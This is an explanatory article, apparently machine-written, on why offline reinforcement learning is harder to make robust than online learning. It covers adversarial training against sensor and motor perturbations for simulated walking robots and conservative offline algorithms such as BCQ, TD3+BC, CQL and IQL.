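# Why offline reinforcement learning is harder to make robust than online learning

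## Online learning, offline learning and robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical reward. In online reinforcement learning, the classical form, the agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts its behavior. An offline agent must learn to act well using only a fixed set of experience that people or some other controller produced earlier.

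Both online and offline agents may have to work in conditions that differ from those of their training, such as sensor errors, weakened motors or slippery floors. An agent is robust if it still performs reasonably well in such conditions. Engineers often try to make an online agent robust by disturbing it on purpose while it learns. In adversarial training, they choose the disturbances that hurt its performance most. An offline agent learns from recorded data, which does not contain the results of disturbances that nobody applied during the recording. This is the usual reason for thinking that offline agents are harder to make robust.

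### The decision problem

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) tested simulated walking robots whose joint motors can weaken. The simplest, the one-legged Hopper, will serve as the example because it shows all the parts of the problem.

The state s describes the robot's posture and motion at one instant. The action a is a list of torques, one for each motor. After each action, the robot receives a reward r and enters a new state s'. For the Hopper, the reward is its forward speed, plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort (0.001 times the squared size of the torque vector). Together, (s, a, r, s') make up one transition. An episode ends after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls, so a robot that falls misses all the reward it would have received by staying up.

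How the world responds is a matter of probabilities: P(s' | s, a) is the chance of landing in s' after taking action a in state s. A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the standard measure of how good a policy is, its expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

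The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Nobody knows this function in advance, so most of the algorithms in question train a neural network, the critic, to estimate it. They rely on the fact that a Q-value must agree with the Q-value one step later. For each transition the algorithm computes a target, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman,

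r + γQ(s', π(s'))

and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards it. Suppose the Hopper earns a reward of 3 on some step and the critic puts the value of its next action at 200. With γ = 0.99 the target is 3 + 198 = 201, and if the critic's current estimate for the step is 190, the algorithm raises it. Experience supplies s, a, r and s'. It does not supply π(s'), which is the action the present policy would choose next, and the robot that produced the transition may have done something else at that point.

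### Acting, or working from a record

Online learning runs in a loop. The robot acts with its current policy, the algorithm stores the transitions and updates the critic and the policy, and the robot acts again with the new policy. If the critic overestimates the value of an odd lunge, the robot will eventually try it and fall, and the poor reward will lower the estimate.

In the offline setting, the algorithm gets only a dataset of tuples (s, a, r, s'). The policy that produced them, called the behaviour policy, may be an expert controller, a half-trained one, random motion, or a mixture. The algorithm can reuse the dataset but cannot add to it, so if it overrates an action that the dataset lacks, the error remains unless the algorithm has some other guard against it. The learned policy is still judged as an online agent would be, by how much reward it earns once it runs in the environment.

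The terminology is not quite settled. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that "off-policy" learning, which can use data from any policy, often still collects new data, as "batch" learning sometimes does. Papers also classify simulators differently. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) counts an agent as online whenever it can query its environment, whether simulated or physical. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) classes training in a simulator as offline, because the robot itself does not learn while it works. This section counts simulator training as online, because robustness depends on whether the agent can try an action and see the result.

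*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues that most real-life problems require offline learning because experiments in the task environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Jiang and Xie add that where patients, students or customers are part of the environment, an accurate simulator is hard to build, and an online learner makes its worst decisions early, before it has learned much.

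Doctors treat septic shock with norepinephrine to raise blood pressure, but have little trial evidence on when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, derived a rule offline from the hospital records of 3,608 patients in California. At each hour, the state consisted of the patient's characteristics, vital signs, laboratory values and organ support, and the action was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. An online learner would have had to try both starting and withholding the drug in very sick patients and observe who died. In records from other hospitals, patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). This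 is an association in observational data, and it was no longer statistically significant when the models used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. Nobody has yet treated patients by this rule, and the paper calls for randomised trials first.

Learning on a real robot can damage the hardware and requires a lot of practice. Researchers often train policies in a physics simulator instead, but simulators get friction and contact somewhat wrong, and the policies perform worse on the real machine. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, wanted to avoid both risky exploration and the simulator. They used recorded data to train a network to predict how the four-legged robot ANYmal D moves, then trained a walking policy on the network's predictions. They report that the policy worked on the physical robot, and believe it is the first walking policy learned in this model-based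 way entirely from offline data.

### What can go wrong, and when

Ayabe and colleagues divide robustness in offline learning by when the problem occurs. Test-time robustness concerns a policy that learned from sound data but then meets conditions the data did not cover, while training-time robustness concerns a policy that learns from flawed data.

At test time, a disturbance can enter the control loop at different points. An observation perturbation affects the robot's sensors but not its body, so the policy receives a posture slightly different from the true posture s. The usual defence is to make the policy smooth, so that it chooses nearly the same torques for nearly the same postures and a small sensor error does little damage.

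An action perturbation leaves the sensors alone and changes what the motors do. Ayabe and colleagues write it as

a' = a + δ ⊙ a

where ⊙ means that each torque has its own multiplier. With δ limited to the range from −0.3 to 0.3, a joint delivers anything between 70 and 130 percent of the torque that the policy asked for. They hold δ constant for a whole episode, which resembles a worn motor more than it resembles noise. Smoothness is not enough here. The robot reads its posture correctly, sends the torque that has always worked, and gets 70 percent of it. It needs actions that still keep it upright after the loss.

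A dynamics perturbation changes how the environment itself responds, for example when the floor is icier or the robot carries a load. Dynamics and action perturbations overlap. If a knee always delivers 70 percent of its torque, the policy faces transition probabilities P(s' | s, a + δ ⊙ a) instead of P(s' | s, a). Much of the theory deals with changed dynamics, so it is also relevant to weak motors.

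Robustness to corrupted training data is a separate problem from robustness to disturbances at test time. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) covers alterations to the states, actions, rewards or next states in the dataset. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) alters the same elements, either randomly or adversarially, in a chosen percentage of the transitions. Similar terms are used for test-time disturbances, but they describe different things. A corrupted action in a dataset is a false record, in which a torque is paired with a result that some other torque produced. When a weak knee changes an action at test time, the result is real and the policy has to deal with it. An agent can need protection from both, and *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement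 Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) includes tests that train agents on corrupted data and then also disturb their observations at test time.

### The worst case

"Robust" needs a number attached to it, and the usual choice is the return under the worst disturbance from an agreed set. If Δ is the set of allowed disturbances and J(π, δ) is the return of policy π under disturbance δ, the aim is to find the policy that achieves

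max over π of ( min over δ in Δ of J(π, δ) )

The policy is chosen first, and then the disturbance that is worst for that policy, so a single policy has to cope with every disturbance in the set.

As an invented example, suppose a fast gait earns a return of 3,000 with healthy motors and 400 with the worst allowed weakness in the knee, while a cautious gait earns 2,400 and 1,800. Ordinary reinforcement learning would produce the fast gait, while the worst-case objective would produce the cautious one, which earns 600 less when the motors are healthy. If Δ contains no disturbance, the two objectives coincide. As Δ grows, the policy has to give up more return under normal conditions to protect against the worst case. A worst-case return therefore means little unless Δ is also stated.

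Theoretical papers state the same aim for a robust Markov decision process, in which the set contains environments. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) starts from a nominal environment, the undisturbed one that produced the data, and includes every environment whose transition probabilities lie within a distance σ of the nominal ones. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The value of σ limits how much the environment can vary, as the limit of 0.3 does for the robot's motors.

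### Two gaps

Distribution shift, a mismatch between the data and what the policy will encounter, is a common explanation for the difficulties of offline learning. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two such mismatches in robust offline learning. One is between the behaviour policy and the policy to be learned, and the other, which does not arise in ordinary offline learning, is between the nominal environment and the disturbed one.

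Let d(π, P) be how often each state-action pair occurs when policy π runs in environment P. The dataset is a sample from d(β, P₀), where β is the behaviour policy and P₀ is the nominal environment. Ordinary offline learning requires information about d(π, P₀), which differs from the data distribution only in the policy. Robust offline learning requires information about d(π, P) for the worst P in the uncertainty set, so both the policy and the environment differ from those that produced the data.

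The vasopressin study shows both gaps. In the external hospital records, clinicians started the drug in 31 percent of patients, whereas the rule would have started it in 87 percent. Even when the rule recommended vasopressin and the patient received it, only 14 percent of these 2,362 patients received it in the hour that the rule proposed. The rule therefore differs greatly from the practice that generated the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the limit of such departures. If the behaviour policy never visits a state that the best policy would reach, the dataset holds no information about what to do there. The gap between environments appears when a new hospital adopts the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues caution that the rule may transfer poorly to groups with little representation in the original records, and none of their data come from low- or middle-income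 countries.

For the walking robot, the gaps make each other worse. A weak knee lets the body sag into postures that no healthy gait passes through, and the old controller never had reason to use the torque needed to recover from them. A similar difficulty appears in the theory. Ordinary offline methods often guard against thin data by subtracting a penalty from uncertain value estimates. Shi and Chi point out that the standard penalty no longer applies to worst-case values, because they depend on the estimated environment in a highly nonlinear way.

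An online learner closes the policy gap as it trains, because its newest data come from a policy close to its current one. It closes the environment gap only if someone disturbs the environment during training. Learning in a simulator can also add an environment gap, because the learner's nominal environment then includes all the simulator's errors. An offline learner with recordings from the physical robot starts from the right physics, but this advantage fades as the robot wears and the recordings age.

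### The claim to test

The claim that offline reinforcement learning is harder to make robust than online learning is too vague to be true or false. A testable version is that, for a given set of disturbances, a learner restricted to a dataset from the nominal environment ends up with a lower worst-case return than a learner that can act and collect its own data. Whether this holds could well depend on the disturbances, because a policy must handle sensor errors, weak motors and changed friction in different ways. A corrupted dataset is a separate problem with separate remedies.

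The difficulty also depends on the data. The same algorithm may produce quite different results from a recording of one expert gait than from a recording of many gaits, some of them clumsy. Most of the difficulty would go away if the dataset included runs with a weak knee, along with actions suited to it and their true outcomes. Such data could be collected in principle, but Ayabe and colleagues consider this impractical in most cases. The amount of data matters as well. Blanchet and colleagues say that modern online methods need millions to billions of samples. If a comparison gives one method far more data than the other, the result reflects that imbalance as well as the difference between online and offline learning.

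The comparison also depends on how the online learner was trained. It might have trained in an undisturbed simulator, in a simulator with an adversary, or on the physical robot, though *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* describes training on the physical robot as far from standard practice. Only the learner with an adversary received adversarial training. One that trained in the undisturbed simulator has no experience of a weak knee either, so if it stays on its feet longer than an offline agent when the knee gives way, something other than training on such disturbances must explain the difference.

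## What adversarial training takes from the environment

Adversarial training adds a second learner, the adversary, which controls a disturbance within fixed limits and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Training the two against each other approximates the worst-case objective.

### One round of training

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushes on their bodies. On the Hopper, the adversary applies a force to the foot.

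1. The algorithm freezes the agent's policy and runs agent and adversary together in the simulator. At each step both receive the state s, the agent picks its torques a, the adversary picks a force b, and the simulator computes the next state s' from s, a and b.
2. The algorithm updates the adversary, so that forces that led to a low return become more likely.
3. It freezes the adversary, runs the pair again, and records each disturbed step with the reward that followed.
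4. It updates the agent's policy on these records, and the next round begins.

Pinto and colleagues follow the same cycle but train the agent first, against an adversary with random initial settings. Their adversary applies forces because many errors in a simulator act like forces. Extra friction, for instance, acts as a force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion. The Hopper's adversary learned to push the robot horizontally in mid-air and upward when its foot was on the ground, which reduces its grip. When the experimenters changed the friction after training, the returns of ordinary policies fell sharply, while those of adversarially trained policies fell less. Adversarial training barely lowered the Hopper's returns in undisturbed conditions, where the best policy scored 3,590, compared with 3,614 for the best ordinary one.

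*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models sensor errors with a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary replaces the true state s with a false reading ŝ from an allowed set B(s). The Hopper's state has 11 numbers, and the adversary could shift each normalised number by up to 0.075.

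A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained such an adversary in alternation with the agent. Once the policy is frozen, the policy and the environment together form an ordinary decision problem for the adversary, whose action is the false reading. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary by running the policy as a black box. Training the agent is harder because it never receives the true state, so its best response may depend on earlier readings. Policies with a memory withstood attacks better in all four test environments.

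Action-robust methods let the adversary interfere with the torques. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines two forms of interference. In one, the robot executes (1 − α)a + αb, a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b, so α = 0 is the ordinary problem. In the other, the adversary occasionally takes over completely. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes this second form as an adversary that performs the worst possible action with probability at most ρ. Either adversary can change its interference from step to step, whereas the weak knee in the tests by Ayabe and colleagues stays equally weak for a whole episode.

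Domain randomisation is related to these methods but has no adversary. The engineer randomly varies simulator parameters, such as mass or friction, and the agent trains in all the variants. The agent experiences the actual consequences of disturbances, but the variations are not chosen to target the weak points of its current policy.

### Why a fixed dataset is enough for images

Image classifiers undergo adversarial training too, and they need no environment for it. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) gives the objective as

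min over θ of ( max over x' near x of L(x', y; θ) )

where x is a picture, y its label, θ the settings of the network and L its error. The inner step looks for a slightly altered picture x' on which the network does worst. The label y stays the same throughout, because a picture of a cat with a few altered pixels still shows a cat. The algorithm can therefore compute as many altered pictures as it needs and already has the right answer to each. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters the picture in k small steps, each in the direction that raises the error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) puts the training time at k times that of ordinary training. The extra cost is all computation.

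In control, the reward r and the next state s' take the place of the label, and they result from the action that the motors executed. If an algorithm changes the torque in a stored transition, the old r and s' no longer apply. Keeping them would create a false record like those in a corrupted dataset. Which information is missing depends on where the disturbance enters.

| Perturbation | What the undisturbed data contain | The unknown outcome |
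|---|---|---|
| Observation | What followed the torque chosen for the true posture | What follows in the true posture when the policy chooses its torque for a false one |
| Action | What followed the full torque | What follows when the joint delivers a different torque |
| Dynamics | What followed the torque on the normal floor, with no push | What follows the same torque on ice, or during a push |

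Small observation errors come closest to the image case, because a torque that suits the true posture still suits it when the sensor is slightly off. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues builds a defence on this. It proves that the value a policy π loses to the worst observation adversary is at most

C · max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

D is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical action probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. C is a constant that depends on γ and the largest reward. The training therefore penalises policies whose actions change much under small changes in the reading. Computing this penalty requires a list of visited states but no response from the environment. On the Hopper, the penalty raised the return under the strongest attack tested from 733 to between 1,224 and 1,403, depending on how the algorithm computed the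 penalty. The proof gives little assurance, because at γ = 0.99, C is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no value can exceed 100 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if D stays below about 0.01.

Smoothness also cannot fix a policy that is fragile for other reasons. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed an exact optimal policy for an agent on a small grid, without a neural network. An adversary that shifts the agent's perceived position by one cell repeatedly drives it into a trap. A controller with memory, computed for that adversary, prevents almost all the damage.

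Applying the image recipe to control without such changes has worked poorly. The 2020 experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns only from what its current policy has just done, and fed it false readings computed from its own value estimates. With false readings in half the training steps, the Hopper's return without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174, and with false readings in every step it fell to 6. A similar baseline in the 2021 paper scored 2,755 without an attack, so the implementation may explain part of the 2020 failure. But under the worst attack, that baseline scored only 291, less than the 636 of ordinary PPO.

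### What interaction supplies

Adversarial training uses the environment to observe the outcomes of disturbed steps, to update the adversary as the policy changes, and to measure the worst-case return.

A disturbance can have a delayed effect, as when a push hardly slows the Hopper but leaves it leaning, and it falls many steps later. An adversary that learns by running against the policy can find such effects. Earlier attacks on ordinary PPO policies could bring two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, to a stop. The learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues made them run backwards, for returns of −872 and −660. Training ordinary PPO for longer without disturbances had no effect on its return under strong attacks. Training the policy and adversary in turn, with memory and a smoothness penalty, raised the worst return from 636 to 1,772 on the Hopper and from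 −872 to 3,765 on the Ant. Most of the Ant's gain depended on the smoothness penalty, since the same training without it reached only 716.

The adversary has to change along with the policy, because an attack that defeats one policy may not affect the next. Pinto and colleagues warn that an agent could overfit to a fixed adversary. A dataset recorded under one adversary would have the same drawback, since its disturbances target the policy in use at the time. The two learners must also improve at a similar pace. Very strong forces make learning unstable, and an adversary with enough force can prevent the agent from ever succeeding. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the agent even with ordinary limits, and proposes scoring it by the agent's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. A large disturbance then scores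 well only if it causes a correspondingly large cost.

Measuring a worst-case return also requires interacting with the environment, because the evaluator has to search for the worst case. In the 2021 study, the Hopper agent trained with ordinary PPO earned 2,101 under random sensor noise, 1,464 under a critic-based attack, and 636 under the learned adversary. Testing with random noise alone would have given a return more than three times the return under the strongest attack. The experimenters trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each agent and reported the result from the most damaging one.

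Even such a search gives only an upper limit on the true worst-case return, since a better adversary might push it lower. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) attacked one smoothness-trained policy for the two-legged Walker2d with two versions of the same learned attack. The policy's return was 4,101 against an attacker trained with PPO, but 293 against one trained with a different algorithm.

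### Reducing the interaction

Alternating training takes a lot of interaction with the environment because the agent and the adversary each need their own runs. It also works poorly with off-policy algorithms, which reduce interaction by reusing old transitions. Transitions that show how an old policy reacted to false readings are little help in training an adversary to attack the new policy.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training the adversary separately. A false reading affects the environment only through the action the policy then chooses, and the agent's critic already estimates the value of actions. The value of showing the policy π a reading ŝ when the true state is s is therefore the average of Q(s, a) over the actions π would choose given ŝ, apart from a term that rewards randomness. They prove that the best value the adversary can achieve is the negative of the agent's worst value,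 so a single critic serves both.

The method, virtual alternative training (VALT), has two variants. VALT-SOFT gives each allowed reading a probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/τ), where V(s, ŝ) is the value just described. This makes damaging readings more likely, and a smaller τ concentrates the attack on the worst ones. VALT-EPS searches for the worst reading with gradient steps, gives it extra probability, and spreads the remaining probability evenly.

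Both variants build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions. The table gives each method's lowest average return across a range of attacks and, in brackets, the number of environment steps used in training.

| Robot | Alternating training, PPO | Ordinary SAC | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
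| HalfCheetah | 3,504 (10 million) | −51 (1 million) | 2,026 (1 million) | 4,647 (1 million) | 3,584 (1 million) |
| Hopper | 1,806 (10 million) | 2,979 (0.5 million) | 2,947 (0.5 million) | 3,212 (0.5 million) | 2,986 (0.5 million) |
| Walker2d | 2,359 (10 million) | 337 (1.5 million) | 5,180 (1.5 million) | 3,442 (1.5 million) | 4,981 (1.5 million) |
| Ant | 2,408 (20 million) | −1,953 (3 million) | 68 (3 million) | 1,487 (3 million) | 2,757 (3 million) |

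On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS gets a higher worst score than alternating training while using a tenth of the interaction. This advantage doesn't hold on every task, because the smoothness penalty alone does slightly better on Walker2d, and on Ant a PPO agent trained for smoothness reached 3,196 with 10 million steps, more than either variant. Part of the reduction in interaction comes from SAC, which learns from fewer steps than PPO with or without an adversary.

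In the Hopper row, ordinary SAC, with no defence against false readings, kept a return of 2,979, while the alternately trained PPO agent kept 1,806. Nakanishi and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work in which rewarding randomness, as SAC does, produces some robustness by itself. This matters when comparing online and offline agents, because an online agent can withstand disturbances well without having practised against them.

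VALT still collects data throughout training, some of it under disturbance. On the HalfCheetah, the agent always acted on disturbed readings. On the Ant, this made VALT-SOFT so pessimistic that training broke down, but an even mixture of true and disturbed readings generally worked well.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, apply a similar idea to actions. They change the critic's target to

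r + γ · min over δ of Q(s', π(s') + δ)

where no component of δ may exceed a limit ε. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward is 3 and the critic values the Hopper's next intended torque at 200, but the worst torque within the limit at 150. With γ = 0.99 the ordinary target is 201, and the new one is 151.5. Because each target uses the worst-case value of the next step, the critic comes to represent a disturbance that continues for the whole episode.

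A second critic estimates returns without disturbance, and the algorithm trains the policy to increase a weighted mixture of both critics' estimates. When improving the two estimates would require conflicting changes to the policy, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each change. With TD3, another off-policy algorithm, leaving out this correction cut the Hopper's return under one of the stronger attacks from 2,554 to 1,025.

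During training, the TD3 version computes the worst-case disturbance but never executes it. The robot carries out its own action with a little exploration noise. This version earned 3,618 on the undisturbed Hopper and 914 under the strongest attack, while ordinary TD3 earned 3,155 and 621. The PPO version did better under that attack, earning 2,575 compared with 1,473 for ordinary PPO. These figures probably overstate the method's robustness, because the strongest attack uses a critic trained on the same kind of target as the defence. The experiments did not include an adversary that learned by running against the finished policy.

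Random noise was an unreliable substitute in the same experiments. Training with it raised TD3's return on the Ant under the strongest attack from 719 to 2,130, but lowered PPO's on Walker2d from 1,319 to 899.

Both 2025 methods use the critic to evaluate actions that the robot has not taken in that state, so they rely on new data to correct its bad estimates. Without further data collection, those errors would distort the choice of disturbances as well as the policy. Nakanishi and colleagues do not cover learning from prior data, and they mention out-of-distribution problems as one of its difficulties. One compromise is to train a policy offline and then interact with the environment only to fine-tune it against an adversary.

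The shortcut also works only for disturbances that act through the action. A false sensor reading makes the policy choose a different torque, and a weak motor delivers a different torque, so in both cases Q(s, a) gives a value for the result. It gives no value for the result of a push on the foot or an icy floor, because the same torque in the same posture then leads to a different next state. Training against such disturbances requires applying or modeling them, and preparing for them can be very hard even for an online learner if it trains only in the undisturbed environment.

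### What online adversarial training does not guarantee

Training an image classifier against one strong attack seems to protect it against many. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that networks trained against PGD also resisted a wide range of other attacks. The evidence in control is less encouraging. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out that an alternately trained agent may adapt to the type of attacker it meets in training. The paper compares the adversary of Zhang and colleagues with a new one, which first chooses a direction to push the policy's action and then searches for a false reading that pushes it that way. Against each adversary, the agents trained with it did better than those trained with the other. The paper judges training against the new adversary more robust overall because those agents had the larger advantage. In later,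 broader tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, the older method's worst score was better than the newer one's on three of the four robots, so the ranking depends on which attacks the evaluator includes.

One response is to train against several adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) found that agents trained against a single adversary coped fairly well with simple action noise, but agents trained against a group were better protected against a newly learned adversary. The method updates only the most damaging members of the group. When the researchers updated all of them, the agent performed poorly even against the worst adversary in its own training group.

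Adversarial training may also fail to fix the underlying weakness. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a study in which adversarially trained policies were highly sensitive to changes in much the same directions as ordinary policies.

The training loop also may not settle on a best policy. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that, among policies without memory, there is not always one that is best in every state under its worst observation adversary. Protecting the value of one state can mean giving up value in another. Adversarial training can also lower performance in the undisturbed environment. In tests by Nie and colleagues, agents trained alongside an action adversary scored 1,461 on undisturbed HalfCheetah, compared with 9,745 for ordinary TD3.

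All these results come from simulators, where falls do no damage. The alternately trained Hopper of 2021 needed 5 million steps, or at least 5,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, and more if the robot kept falling. A physical robot would have to go through all of them against an adversary whose reward rises when the robot falls.

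## Why offline methods stay close to their data, and what that rules out

Offline training doesn't make the robot fall, but the critic also doesn't get the corrections that falls provide. Most offline algorithms therefore use conservative learning, which keeps the policy near the recorded actions or lowers value estimates where data are scarce. A robot with a weak motor may need actions very different from the recorded ones, so conservative learning can limit robustness.

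### How value errors arise

The critic's target includes Q(s', π(s')), the value of an action that may not appear in the data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting error extrapolation error. Without data near (s', π(s')), the critic's estimate can be arbitrarily bad. Some error can remain even when the data contain the action, because a few recorded outcomes may differ from the average outcome. The critic also fits common transitions best, and the new policy may produce different ones.

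The critic's errors can average zero and still make its training targets too high, because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. In an invented example, five torques in state s' all have a true value of 100. The data contain one of them, and the critic values it correctly. Its errors for the other four are −30, −10, +10 and +30, which average zero. The policy picks the torque with the estimate of 130. With a reward of 3 and γ = 0.99, the target is 3 + 0.99 × 130 = 131.7, when it should be 3 + 0.99 × 100 = 102.

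The inflated value then enters the target for the previous step, and so on back through the episode, with each step adding new error. If the policy's choice adds an overestimate of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the accumulated error E converges to the solution of E = 0.99(E + 1), which is 99.

An offline agent cannot correct its value estimates by trying the actions. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help an online agent by leading it to explore actions it knows little about.

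They demonstrated the problem on the Hopper with DDPG, the off-policy algorithm from which TD3 developed. In one experiment, two agents trained side by side on the same transitions, but only one chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. Both agents used the same algorithm and data, so the gap came from whether an agent's own choices shaped the data. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million transitions from an expert. It soon preferred non-expert actions that its critic overrated, and failed to learn the task. Value estimates were also unstable on a dataset recorded with heavy random noise to cover many actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness on Atari video games, where standard algorithms trained on one policy's data did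 worse than that policy.

Importance sampling evaluates a policy without a critic, but it also favours policies close to the data. For each action in a recorded episode, it divides the new policy's probability of that action by the behaviour policy's, then multiplies the episode's return by all of these ratios. Jiang and Xie show that the number of episodes this requires can grow in proportion to C^H, where C is the largest such ratio for a single action and H is the number of steps. If the behaviour policy picks each of two actions half the time and the new policy always picks the same one, C is 2, and C^H is about a million for 20 steps. Over long episodes, C^H stays small only if C is very close to 1, which means that the new policy barely differs from the behaviour policy.

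### Four ways of staying close

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues propose, limits the actions that the algorithm may consider. In a problem with few states and actions, the target becomes

r + γ · max of Q(s', a') over the actions a' that the data contain in s'

In the example above, only the recorded torque qualifies, so the target is the correct 102. The paper proves that in a deterministic environment, with data recorded as whole episodes, the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every recorded state.

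Torques vary continuously, and a robot rarely repeats a posture exactly. The version of BCQ for robots therefore trains a generative model that proposes n torques similar to those recorded in similar states. A second network can shift each proposal by at most Φ, and the policy takes the result with the highest value. With one proposal and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the data, while with many proposals and a large Φ it approaches ordinary Q-learning. BCQ can improve on poor data, and in one test it clearly outperformed its demonstrator, an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and noisily otherwise.

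Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a much smaller change to an existing algorithm. Their method, TD3+BC, adds a behaviour-cloning term to TD3, so that the policy maximises the average over the dataset of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's values, which keeps the balance between the two terms independent of the scale of the rewards. If that average is 200, λ is 0.0125. To move 0.10 away from a recorded torque, the policy then needs a critic whose value still rises by 16 per unit of torque at that point. A steeper rise would carry it further, so TD3+BC has no fixed limit.

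Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning in which a score of 0 matches random motion and 100 matches an expert. Its scores totaled 979, compared with 595 for pure imitation. On data from a half-trained Hopper policy, TD3+BC scored 99.5 and imitation scored 30.0. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a de facto standard baseline, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still recommends it as a simple and strong baseline.

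Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic instead of the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this penalty to the critic's usual training error:

α · average over s of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions ]

The first part of the bracket is a smooth version of the maximum. In the example with five torques, the bracket is about 130 − 100 = 30, and training reduces it by lowering the estimate of 130 and raising the recorded torque's estimate of 100. The constant α sets the penalty's strength. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly, the critic's estimate of the policy's value does not exceed the true value.

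They also show that a basic form of the method has the same effect as penalising the policy for its distance from the behaviour policy β, with the distance in each state defined as

D(π, β) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ( π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 )

Copying the behaviour policy gives a distance of 0. Always choosing a torque that the behaviour policy chose 5 percent of the time gives a distance of 1/0.05 − 1 = 19. Lowering the values of rare actions therefore has much the same effect as restricting the policy directly.

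On expert data for the Hopper task, SAC without a safeguard scored 0.7, while imitation scored 109.0 and CQL 109.9. On a mixture of random and expert data, imitation scored only 10.1 and CQL 110.5. CQL's safeguard made little difference on Hopper data from random motion, where SAC scored 11.3 and CQL 10.8.

CQL's guarantee of conservative value estimates covers only the environment that produced the data, not disturbances to it. An estimate that is safely low for a normal Hopper can therefore be much too high for one with a weak knee.

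Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks the critic about an unseen action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second network, V(s), to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in each state. The critic's target becomes r + γV(s'), which no longer contains π(s'). To train V, the algorithm minimises

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

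The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. A larger τ penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so V moves towards the value of the best recorded action. If the data contain two equally common torques worth 80 and 120, V is 100 at τ = 0.5 and 116 at τ = 0.9.

The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving each a weight of

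exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T )

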